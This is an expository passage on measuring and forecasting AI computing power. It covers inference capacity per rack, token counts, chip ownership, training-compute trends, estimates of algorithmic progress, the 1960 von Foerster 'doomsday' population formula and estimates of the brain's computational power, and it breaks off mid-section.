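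The model handles text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and each request has two stages. In the first stage, the chips process the whole prompt at once. They do many calculations for each weight they read from memory, so their calculating speed limits how fast this stage runs. In the second stage, they write the answer one token at a time and read the model's weights again at each step. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights at half a byte each, or 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips can read 576 terabytes per second, so one pass over the weights takes about 0.9 milliseconds, even if the rack is serving only one person.

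Operators therefore serve many users at once, so that reading the weights once produces a token for each user. But the chips also have to read a stored record of each user's conversation, called the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. While reading from memory, the chips can use spare arithmetic capacity to start on the next batch of prompts. Adding users raises a rack's output until arithmetic capacity becomes the limit, at about 870 users with prompts of 8,000 tokens and about 130 users with prompts of 25,000 tokens.

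H100-equivalents leave all this out, which can hide large differences between chips. The B200 and its successor, the B300, each count as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compared racks of the two chips running the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and found that the newer rack produced up to 2.83 times as much output. By specification, the newer rack is 1.5 times as fast at 4-bit arithmetic and reads memory no faster. SemiAnalysis attributes the gain to its larger memory, which allowed a more efficient way of dividing up the work than would fit on the older rack.

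Fast links between chips help for a related reason. When a model is spread over 72 chips that can exchange data quickly, each chip holds and reads a smaller part of the weights, which leaves more memory for users' conversations. AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, benefit especially. According to Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks such systems, the results of an agent's searches and commands typically add a lot to the stored text, the model writes only a few hundred tokens, and that text is used again at the next step.

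Nvidia reports that its newest Blackwell racks run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its older H200 chips. The gain in 8-bit operations per watt of rated chip power is only about 1.3 times. The 20-fold figure is the manufacturer's best case for one model at one required speed, so it can't serve as a general conversion factor. Still, marketing alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the two figures.

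In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li then applied it to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for 8-bit operations. If they continued for five years, these rates would multiply capacity by about 2,060 and 119 respectively, for the same hardware purchases.

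One year of data is too little to establish a trend, and gains from larger memory and faster links may come in steps, as gains in performance per dollar do. In May, Epoch AI had expected the capacity to serve a fixed model to grow only 3.4 times a year, the same rate as the slower-growing of two inputs, arithmetic (3.4 times a year) and memory bandwidth (4.1 times). Still, even an imperfect measure of inference capacity is more useful than a count of H100-equivalents for forecasting how many AI agents could work at once.

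### Counting tokens

Unlike a count of chips, which measures the computing available, a count of tokens measures the computing people used. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's Blackwell racks at the end of 2025 could supply if they all ran Kimi K2.6. These chips made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. A theoretical calculation overstated their output, so the researchers adjusted it to match 111 test runs of a near-identical earlier model on real hardware. In the adjusted calculation, the chips reach 65 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of peak memory speed.

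| Prompt length (tokens) | Answer length (tokens) | Output tokens per second, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 1,000 | 500 million |

The same chips running the same model can thus produce 40 times as many tokens for short requests as for long ones, so any single figure for the stock's capacity in tokens must specify the kind of request.

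Figures on how much AI is used are less complete. By May 2026 Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products, or about 3 quadrillion a month. The newsletter Exponential View estimated that all providers together process 40 quadrillion a quarter, or about 5 billion per second. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. These totals include both the tokens that models read and those they write. If Google's requests have eight tokens of prompt for each token of answer, its models write only about 130 million tokens per second.

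Both Google's token total and the worldwide estimate had been growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as the hardware's capacity to serve a fixed model. At these rates, tokens would multiply by 100,000 in five years and capacity by about 450, so hardware growth alone can't sustain the trend. Providers can close some of the gap by using idle chips, and more by cutting the computation per token. Prices will rise if providers can't keep up with demand.

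The main problem with using tokens as a stand-in for computation is that some take much less arithmetic than others. Each token takes roughly two operations for each weight the model uses. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its trillion weights, so each of its tokens takes about 64 billion operations. A model that uses a tenth as many weights needs about a tenth of the arithmetic, but its tokens count the same. Prices vary accordingly. Some Apple engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6.

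A company can also multiply its token count without anyone asking for more AI output, for example by putting an AI summary above every search result. Token counts therefore do badly on two of the six tests for a candidate quantity, which are whether the unit keeps the same meaning and whether the number is hard to inflate.

### Idle chips, and who uses the rest

A sold chip may still be in a warehouse. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI hardware, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, though it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 16 million were running if the usual delay is one quarter, and 12 million if it is two.

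The idle share is large because the stock is growing fast. If the stock triples every year and chips take three months to install, about 24 per cent of it is uninstalled at any time. If the stock only doubled every year, the share would be 16 per cent. When sales slow down, the working stock therefore grows faster than the sold stock for a while, as installers catch up.

Chips that are running are also not always fully used. Anthropic has lowered its customers' usage limits at busy hours and rewarded them for working at quieter ones, which suggests that it has spare capacity then. Companies seldom publish how busy their chips are over a whole day, so how much arithmetic the world's AI chips actually perform is much less certain than how much they could perform.

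Epoch AI's best guess is that the five developers of the most advanced models together used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10 to 15 per cent of the total in operation. Anthropic probably had at least a million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned about 5 million and Meta 2.3 million, but both also use their chips for things like recommending videos and ranking advertisements, and Google rents many of its chips to other companies. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data.

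This matters to anyone who uses the world's stock to forecast the best models, because the leading developers can expand faster than the stock for some years by taking a larger share. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent between them and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's triples. After five years they would have about 84 per cent. Their growth could then hardly exceed the world's, so to keep quadrupling they would need the world's stock to quadruple too. Spending on AI hardware and data centres, which was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, would then have to more than double every year. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so their combined share has probably risen further.

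### The largest single sites

Two other series follow the biggest installations instead of the total. One, built by Epoch AI, covers more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. The performance of the leading ones grew 2.5 times a year, while their power needs and hardware cost doubled annually. (That 2.5 has no connection with the identical figure for new chips since 2024, but it would be easy to confuse them.)

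The other tracks the record for the largest AI data centre, which Epoch AI finds has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A Google site held the record then, with 80,000 H100-equivalents. The record passed 200,000 in February 2025, when xAI expanded its Colossus 1 site in Memphis, and by November 2026 it was held by Colossus 2, also in Memphis, with 1.5 million. Doubling every seven months means growing 3.3 times a year, which is faster than new chip sales have grown since 2024 and faster than the earlier supercomputers grew. Some of the world's new capacity has evidently gone into making single sites larger.

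Like the record series for calculation speed, this one can never fall, and a single project can determine its growth for months. Unlike most of the other candidates, it lets forecasters see some of its future. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so any site that will hold the record in early 2028 is probably already under construction. If the trend continued from November 2026, the record would reach about 6 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Meta's Hyperion site, which Epoch AI expects to be more than twice the size of Colossus 2 by then, would have 3.7 million. Unless a larger project is under way somewhere, growth in the size of single sites is about to slow.

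## Compute used to train a model, with and without better algorithms

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a single model, measured in FLOP. It excludes the other work done by AI chips, most of which are not being used to build the next leading model. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute", argued for plotting training compute. OpenAI thought it was more likely than the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre to track how powerful the best models are.

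### Two ways to estimate it

Developers often don't publish training compute, so outsiders work it out. If they know the size of the model and of its training data, they can count the operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter (weight) for each token. Training takes about six, because working out how to adjust the weights adds about four more. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For a model like Kimi K2.6, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

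The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve, typically 30 to 50 per cent in large runs according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*. OpenAI reported that training its image model ImageGPT took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one Nvidia V100 chip, which peaks at 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 30 per cent utilisation, the training compute is 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × (1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 50 per cent, it would be two-thirds more.

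The methods can agree closely. For AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the current boom in 2012, OpenAI got 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by counting operations and 5.0 × 10¹⁷ from the hardware. Most later estimates are rougher. Epoch AI expects its "confident" figures to be within a factor of 3 of the truth, its "likely" ones within 10 and its "speculative" ones within 31. It also counts operations on short and long numbers equally here, though not in its series on chip prices, so a switch to shorter numbers appears as growth.

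### From 3.4 months to 5.2

In OpenAI's series, training compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. The announcement, which AI Impacts reproduces, gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, and the best-fitting line gave 3.43 months. Either rate means more than tenfold growth a year. Before 2012, the doubling time had been about two years.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how long anyone could afford the growth in training compute. The compute used in the largest experiments was growing tenfold a year, while the price of compute fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, the cost would reach $200 billion, or 1 per cent of US GDP, in five or six years. Allowing for cheaper specialised chips, Carey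 estimated that the trend could last 10 years at most.

OpenAI's trend ended much sooner, and well before developers ran out of money. The largest training run in Epoch AI's published summary is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If OpenAI's trend had continued from AlphaGo Zero to that month, the largest run would have used about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, more than 40,000 times as much.

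Later estimates show slower growth, but they differ from one another, mostly because they cover different models. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Training compute of frontier AI models* reports growth for several samples. A model is "notable" if it is highly cited, set a record on a recognised benchmark, is historically important or has many users.

| Sample | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (months) | Growth over five years |
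|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010–24 | 4.1× | 5.9 | 1,200× |
| Ten largest at the time | 2010–24 | 5.3× | 5.0 | 4,200× |
| Ten largest, recent trend | 2018–24 | 4.2× | 5.8 | 1,300× |
| All notable language models | 2017–24 | 9.5× | 3.7 | 77,000× |
| Ten largest language models | 2020–24 | 5.0× | 5.2 | 3,100× |

The outlier, the 9.5-fold rate, comes from language models, which started small and grew quickly until about 2020, when the largest caught up with the largest AI models of any kind. A forecaster who extended that rate would be assuming that this catch-up growth will continue. The cut-off matters much less, because growth since 2010 was between 5.1 and 5.5 times a year for every choice from the five largest models to the twenty largest. In November 2026 Epoch AI was still reporting that the training compute of the five largest language models had grown fivefold a year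 since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of four to six times a year.

The running record, which tracks only the largest model to date, is far more sensitive to the choice of starting model. It grew by a factor of 2.8 a year from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, but by 4.3 a year from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of May 2020, to Grok 4. AlphaGo Zero used unusually large amounts of compute for its time because it played huge numbers of games against itself to generate training data. Epoch AI left it and a sister program out of the recent trend for the ten largest models, and including them lowers that trend's annual growth factor from 4.2 to 3.3.

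The choice of sample also affects which growth curve appears to fit best. For all notable models, a hyperbola fit almost as well as an exponential, scoring only 2.7 points worse on the Bayesian information criterion. For the ten largest, it scored 37 points worse and fit worse in every resampling of the data. The largest training runs, where a runaway trend would matter most, are therefore evidence against hyperbolic growth.

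In data up to mid-2020, training compute grew by a factor of 3.2 a year for all notable models and 6.9 a year for the ten largest. Over five years, these rates compound to 340-fold and 16,000-fold. The actual increase from GPT-3 to Grok 4, just over five years later, was about 1,700-fold. A forecast based on the two rates would have included the actual increase, but its range would have been very wide.

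### More chips, better chips and longer runs

Developers can raise training compute by using more chips, using faster chips or training for longer. Epoch AI measured all three for the ten largest models since 2018. The number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the speed of each chip by 1.41 and the length of training runs by 1.53. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40 per cent of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest.

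Longer runs are the part most likely to stop. For the largest language models since 2020, Epoch AI puts the lengthening at 1.4 times a year, and it calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. The reason is that a developer who waits can start with better chips and better methods. Suppose a run has to finish on a fixed date and uses whatever was available when it began. If L is its length in years and g is the combined rate at which chips and methods improve, the run achieves an amount proportional to

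L × exp(−gL)

This is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35 a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three a year, so g = ln(1.35 × 3) = 1.40 and the best length for a training run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Runs would reach that length in May 2027 (confidence interval August 2025 to September 2029) if they kept lengthening at the same rate.

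The limit is less strict than the formula suggests. The forum post *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* points out that the model assumes developers maximise compute per dollar, whereas in practice they also want to finish quickly. The result also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is very uncertain. If that rate were tenfold a year, the best length for a training run would be only 4.6 months, and the trend in run length would have passed it in mid-2025.

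If training runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Over five years, it would grow by a factor of 580 instead of 3,100. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster, but global chip sales are growing only 2.5-fold a year.

### What the figure for a final run leaves out

The companies with the best models now disclose the least about them. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It gave no number for eight of them and rated only nine of its estimates as high-precision. None of those nine were for models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

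When nothing else is available, Epoch AI infers a model's training compute from its test scores, by finding how much compute other models needed to get similar scores. In checks on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5 this method gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an eighth of the figure for Grok 4, although Epoch AI later expected the two to have cost similar amounts to train. These estimates can't be used to test whether compute predicts scores, because they were derived from scores. For 2026, public estimates are close to guesswork. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, another forum post, suggests 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5, and 2 × 10²⁸ for those of 2028, which would be growth of about 3.9 times a year.

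A second problem is that training now has more than one large stage. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The formula with the factor of 6 describes this stage. In post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Much of this is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Generating the attempts takes a lot of computation that a pre-training total omits.

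Counting only pre-training compute made little difference while pre-training took about 100 times as much compute as post-training, as it did for most language models until late 2024. Then developers learned to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1 per cent of pre-training compute would match it in eight months. If pre-training compute stayed constant, the total would roughly double, but a series that counted only pre-training would show no growth.

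Earlier generations of GPT each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less than GPT-4.5, released that February. New post-training methods could match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. OpenAI could have applied them to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more experiments, training data and time, and it faced pressure from competitors. It therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6.

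A series that keeps only the largest models leaves out GPT-5. The largest models were on trend, but many of them weren't the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have meant 56 times as much.

These estimates cover only the final training run, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's total computation for developing GPT-5 probably rose. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development went from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of the 2024 research compute went to experiments. It is also unclear what to count when a large model writes training data for a smaller one. Reasoning models use extra computation each time they answer, which improves their results but isn't counted in any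 training total.

### Effective compute

Even a perfect record of training compute would miss the effect of better methods. Effective compute tries to include it:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency factor

If a new method reaches a certain score with 10²⁴ FLOP and the old one needs 10²⁵, the efficiency factor is 10. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method then counts as 10²⁶ FLOP with the old one. Researchers estimate the factor by tracking how the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance changes over time. The compute needed to match AlexNet's performance fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or a factor of about 1.7 per year.

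For language models, the standard figure came from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to several hundred systems and found a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, close to threefold a year. With updated data, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the yearly gain is 1.5 to 64 times. The estimate assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now considers "clearly false".

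Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) compares the benefit of extra training data in such a statistical model with the benefit found in experiments that hold the algorithms fixed. The model's figure looks much too low, so its estimate of algorithmic progress includes gains that came from more data. As a first pass, Whitfill thinks the estimated growth rate may be nine times too high, which would reduce a threefold annual gain to about 1.13-fold.

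Other revisions went the opposite way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a follow-up by Ho and others, combined many benchmarks into one capability score and assumed that

score = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. The researchers estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and got 0.168 on average. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. That factor was 4 or 5 with k from Meta's older models and 20 with k from its newer ones, because a smaller k leaves more of the progress to be explained by better methods.

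A simpler approach takes one score at a time and tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* does this and finds that the compute needed halves every two months. Estimates made this way can be badly wrong when they rely on few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute, which would imply a 5¹²-fold, or 240 million-fold, improvement a year. The method also counts gains from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. Distillation reduces the compute needed to match an existing level of ability, but it doesn't help the largest models reach a new one, so multiplying their training compute by 60 for each year of progress would be a mistake.

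The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates near threefold: Epoch AI's older figure, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold, and the threefold result of *The Price of Progress* (2025). *The Price of Progress* bases its result on the falling price of running finished models, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition. Its agreement with the other two is weak confirmation because it doesn't measure the compute needed to train models.

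Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviews this evidence and estimates the gain at about tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Ho suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data, not better algorithms.

### Gains that depend on scale

Multiplying training compute by an efficiency factor assumes that a better method reduces compute by the same proportion in small runs and large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small transformers, the current type of language model, and LSTMs, an older type. They also removed later improvements to see how much each had contributed. Together, the improvements they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying their separate effects would give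 21.7. Even with generous allowances for improvements they couldn't test, the total for small models was under 100, far below 22,000.

The advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew with the size of the training run. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the scale of typical notable models in 2023, the results imply a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is bold, because the LSTM experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of the 2023 models. Still, it explains how measured efficiency could rise so fast when researchers had made few large discoveries.

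It also means the rate depends on the method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token. Their efficiency grows 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth rate by that comparison is zero.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that multiplying the two factors is the wrong model. In the extreme version of its alternative, better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* offers some historical support, because the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and to show that they were useful. But scale can't be the whole explanation. Ho notes that models improved considerably in the year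 to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely cause.

### Five years of compounding

The table applies the main estimates for five years, with training compute growing fivefold a year, or 3,125-fold in total.

| Basis for the algorithmic rate | Gain per year | Gain over five years | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 estimate with Whitfill's correction | 1.13× | 1.8× | 5,800× |
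| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 41× | 130,000× |
| The 2024 estimate | 3× | 243× | 760,000× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 7,800× | 24 million× |
| Ho's 2026 guess | 10× | 100,000× | 310 million× |

Ho's interval for the algorithmic factor, 2 to 50 times a year, compounds over five years to between 32 times and 310 million times, a difference of about 10 million-fold. The interval for training compute, four to six times a year, compounds to a difference of less than eightfold. Almost all the uncertainty in a five-year forecast of effective compute therefore comes from the algorithmic factor. Most of that uncertainty is about the average rate, and an error in the average compounds every year. If the rate instead varied independently from year to year, good and bad years would partly cancel out and the spread would be nearer 1,300-fold.

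Training compute and algorithmic efficiency also can't be forecast independently if efficiency gains depend on scale. In the comparison with LSTMs, efficiency grew 63 per cent a year while training compute grew 4.1-fold a year. If the same relationship held and compute only doubled each year, efficiency would grow about 27 per cent a year. A forecaster who expects growth in training compute to slow should then expect measured algorithmic progress to slow too.

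## Human minds as computing power, alone and added to machines

Before computers, people did all the world's calculating, so the world's computing power was the number of people multiplied by the power of one brain. Brains have changed little in the past few thousand years. Total computing power therefore grew in proportion to population, and a forecaster can plot the trend without knowing how much a brain can do. Population estimates also go back thousands of years, much further than any record of machines.

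A head count doesn't measure what people use their brains for. For most of history, nearly everyone farmed and few could read. When more children go to school, a society's thinking power grows even if its population doesn't.

### People and science feeding each other

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains why population growth might accelerate. A larger population produces more ideas, and everyone can benefit from all of them because using an idea doesn't use it up. Kremer also assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that technology limits how many people the world can feed. Better technology then leads to more people, who have more ideas. The model predicts that the population's growth rate is proportional to its size.

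Valentin2026's two equations, with N for people and S for science, express the same loop and, once both are large, reduce to dN/dt = C₂N². Dividing by N² gives

d(1/N)/dt = −C₂

The reciprocal of the population therefore falls in a straight line. It reaches zero, and N reaches infinity, after a further 1/(C₂N) years.

The equations imply that the growth rate divided by the population always equals C₂, which can be checked against history. The table does this using population figures from DeLong (1998), with the geometric mean of the start and end values as the typical population.

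| Period | Growth per year | Typical population (billions) | Growth per year per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 0.12% | 0.09 | 1.33% |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.21 | 0.21% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.09% | 0.34 | 0.28% |
| 1500–1750 | 0.21% | 0.55 | 0.38% |
| 1750–1850 | 0.51% | 0.93 | 0.55% |
| 1850–1900 | 0.81% | 1.47 | 0.55% |
| 1900–1950 | 0.66% | 2.12 | 0.31% |

Between the first millennium and the late nineteenth century, the growth rate rose 18-fold but the last column rose less than threefold, so the equations are roughly right for that period. They fail for the thousand years before it, when a much smaller population grew almost three times as fast.

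Kremer also compared societies that had been isolated from each other, and found that those with larger initial populations later had faster technological change and population growth. This comparison is better evidence for the loop than total world population, because many curves could fit a single history.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published the best-known forecast based on this kind of growth. Their argument was about cooperation. Crowded animals compete for food, which slows their growth, but people can communicate and work together against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. They let the growth rate depend on some power of the population and estimated that power from 24 population estimates, dating from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was

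N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The formula was typically within 7 per cent of the estimates. The exponent had a margin of error of 0.009, so it was hardly distinguishable from the 1 that Valentin2026's equations require. If it is exactly 1, C₂ is 1 divided by 179 billion, which means that each billion people add 0.56 percentage points to the annual growth rate. The table above shows almost the same figure for 1750 to 1900.

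The predicted date, Friday 13 November 2026, had a margin of error of 5.5 years. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

According to the forecast, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years using only the data available in his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The estimates seemed to be converging, so the forecast had passed what looked like a demanding test. The next table compares the formula with what happened.

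| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 1993 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 2.9% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% |

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter around 1993. In 1994, halfway to the date, population was still ahead of the formula's schedule, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

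The growth rate showed much earlier than the level that the forecast would fail. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy notes that population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since halved. The growth rate given by the formula passed 2.1 per cent around 1980 and kept rising. From then on at the latest, population was growing too slowly for the forecast to come true. But population had earlier risen above the curve, so the curve took more than a decade to catch up. Anyone who extrapolates a stock should therefore check its growth rate as well as its level.

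The date has now passed, with about 8.2 billion people alive. Demographers had correctly objected at the time that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy, but the formula's doubling time did not fall to nine months until the spring of 2025, so this limit would have stopped the trend only a year and a half early. The trend ended because people chose to have fewer children. The forecast stayed close to the actual population for three decades, although Harold Dorn predicted in 1962 that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", as Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) recounts.

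Von Foerster may not have minded the failure. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the paper with him and says von Foerster wanted to show that a fixed model is hopeless for a system that can regulate itself. Von Foerster's paper called for a "peoplo-stat", a control that would keep population steady as a thermostat does temperature.

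The economist Javier Birchenall, whom Slashdot also quotes, instead warns of "the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". A later reanalysis by Yakovenko (2025), *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, supports him. Yakovenko used data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that growth was hyperbolic only from about 1700, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. By DeLong's figures, population doubled only about three times between 1750 and 1998, so the forecast's two thousand years of data contained only a few doublings of the growth it extrapolated. In this century the reciprocal of the population has deviated from the straight line that hyperbolic growth produces, and Yakovenko's new curve peaks around 2030, where the old one went to infinity.

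More flexible equations fit the whole record better but are no more useful for forecasting. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, make the growth rate proportional to exp(Ky), where y is population and K is an adjustable number. K must change from positive to negative around 1970 to match the data. With the pre-1970 value, population becomes infinite as early as 2053. With the later value, it reaches 74 billion in 2260, or halves by 2064 if the Earth can support only 2 billion people and that limit takes effect now. The equation can describe a change of trend after it happens, but it doesn't determine when K will change.

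### Why the loop broke, and how machines might mend it

Economic output can be used instead of population, and it already includes the work of machines. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model to thousands of years of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In the fitted model, an economic explosion is almost inevitable, with a median date of 2047. Roodman calls this implausible but takes it as a sign that the world economy tends towards instability. If the model also includes natural resources, an explosion can turn into a collapse.

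The feedback loop between output and population had broken by the time von Foerster's group published its forecast. In an analysis of whether explosive growth could return, Open Philanthropy argues that more output stopped leading to more people in the late nineteenth century, as families in industrial countries became smaller. More output still bought more machines and better technology, but these alone did not have the increasing returns that acceleration requires.

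The equations lead to a similar result. If N stops responding to S and stays constant, dS/dt = C₂NS gives ordinary exponential growth at the rate C₂N. If discoveries also become harder to make, science grows even more slowly, and the number of researchers must grow exponentially to keep science growing exponentially.

AI might close the loop again. Alexander (2019), in an essay that Valentin2026 recommends, suggests that AI could turn money into researchers, so that economic growth would once more increase the number of minds. Valentin2026's proposed repair follows from the same idea. It keeps both equations and replaces the number of people with the combined computing power of people and machines:

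total = people × weight per person + machine operations per second

The repair now needs something that a head count did not, a figure for what one brain is worth in operations per second.

### What a brain is worth

The most thorough attempt at such a figure is Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

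- estimate the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce what it can do
- take a part of the brain whose job machines can already do, such as the retina, and scale up to the whole
- use the brain's energy consumption and the physical minimum energy for erasing a bit to set an upper limit
- use the rate at which parts of the brain communicate

Carlsmith gives most weight to the first method, which suggests between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain at its tasks, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at less than 10 per cent.

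These are estimates of what would be enough, given the right software and ample memory, not conversion rates. A better program might do everything a brain does with far fewer operations, and a fast chip with too little memory might not do it at all. One researcher who simulated a brain could not store the strengths of all its connections, which would have taken 10,000 terabytes, and had to regenerate the brain's structure at every step.

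An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so it counts as two people at Carlsmith's central figure. It counts as 200 people at the low end of his main range and a fiftieth of a person at the high end.

Another defensible weight is the speed of hand arithmetic. Nordhaus's clerk takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers with a pencil. At that speed, all 8.2 billion people would manage about 1.2 billion additions a second, and a smartphone that performs 10¹² operations a second would be more than 800 times as fast. This weight measures what people can calculate deliberately, while Carlsmith's measures the computing power a machine might need to see, talk and plan as a person does. A forecaster interested in science presumably wants something closer to Carlsmith's, but neither weight measures a person's contribution to science.

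### When machines draw level

Epoch AI assumes that the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were all in operation by the end of March 2026. Their combined peak was 4.0 × 10²² operations per second.

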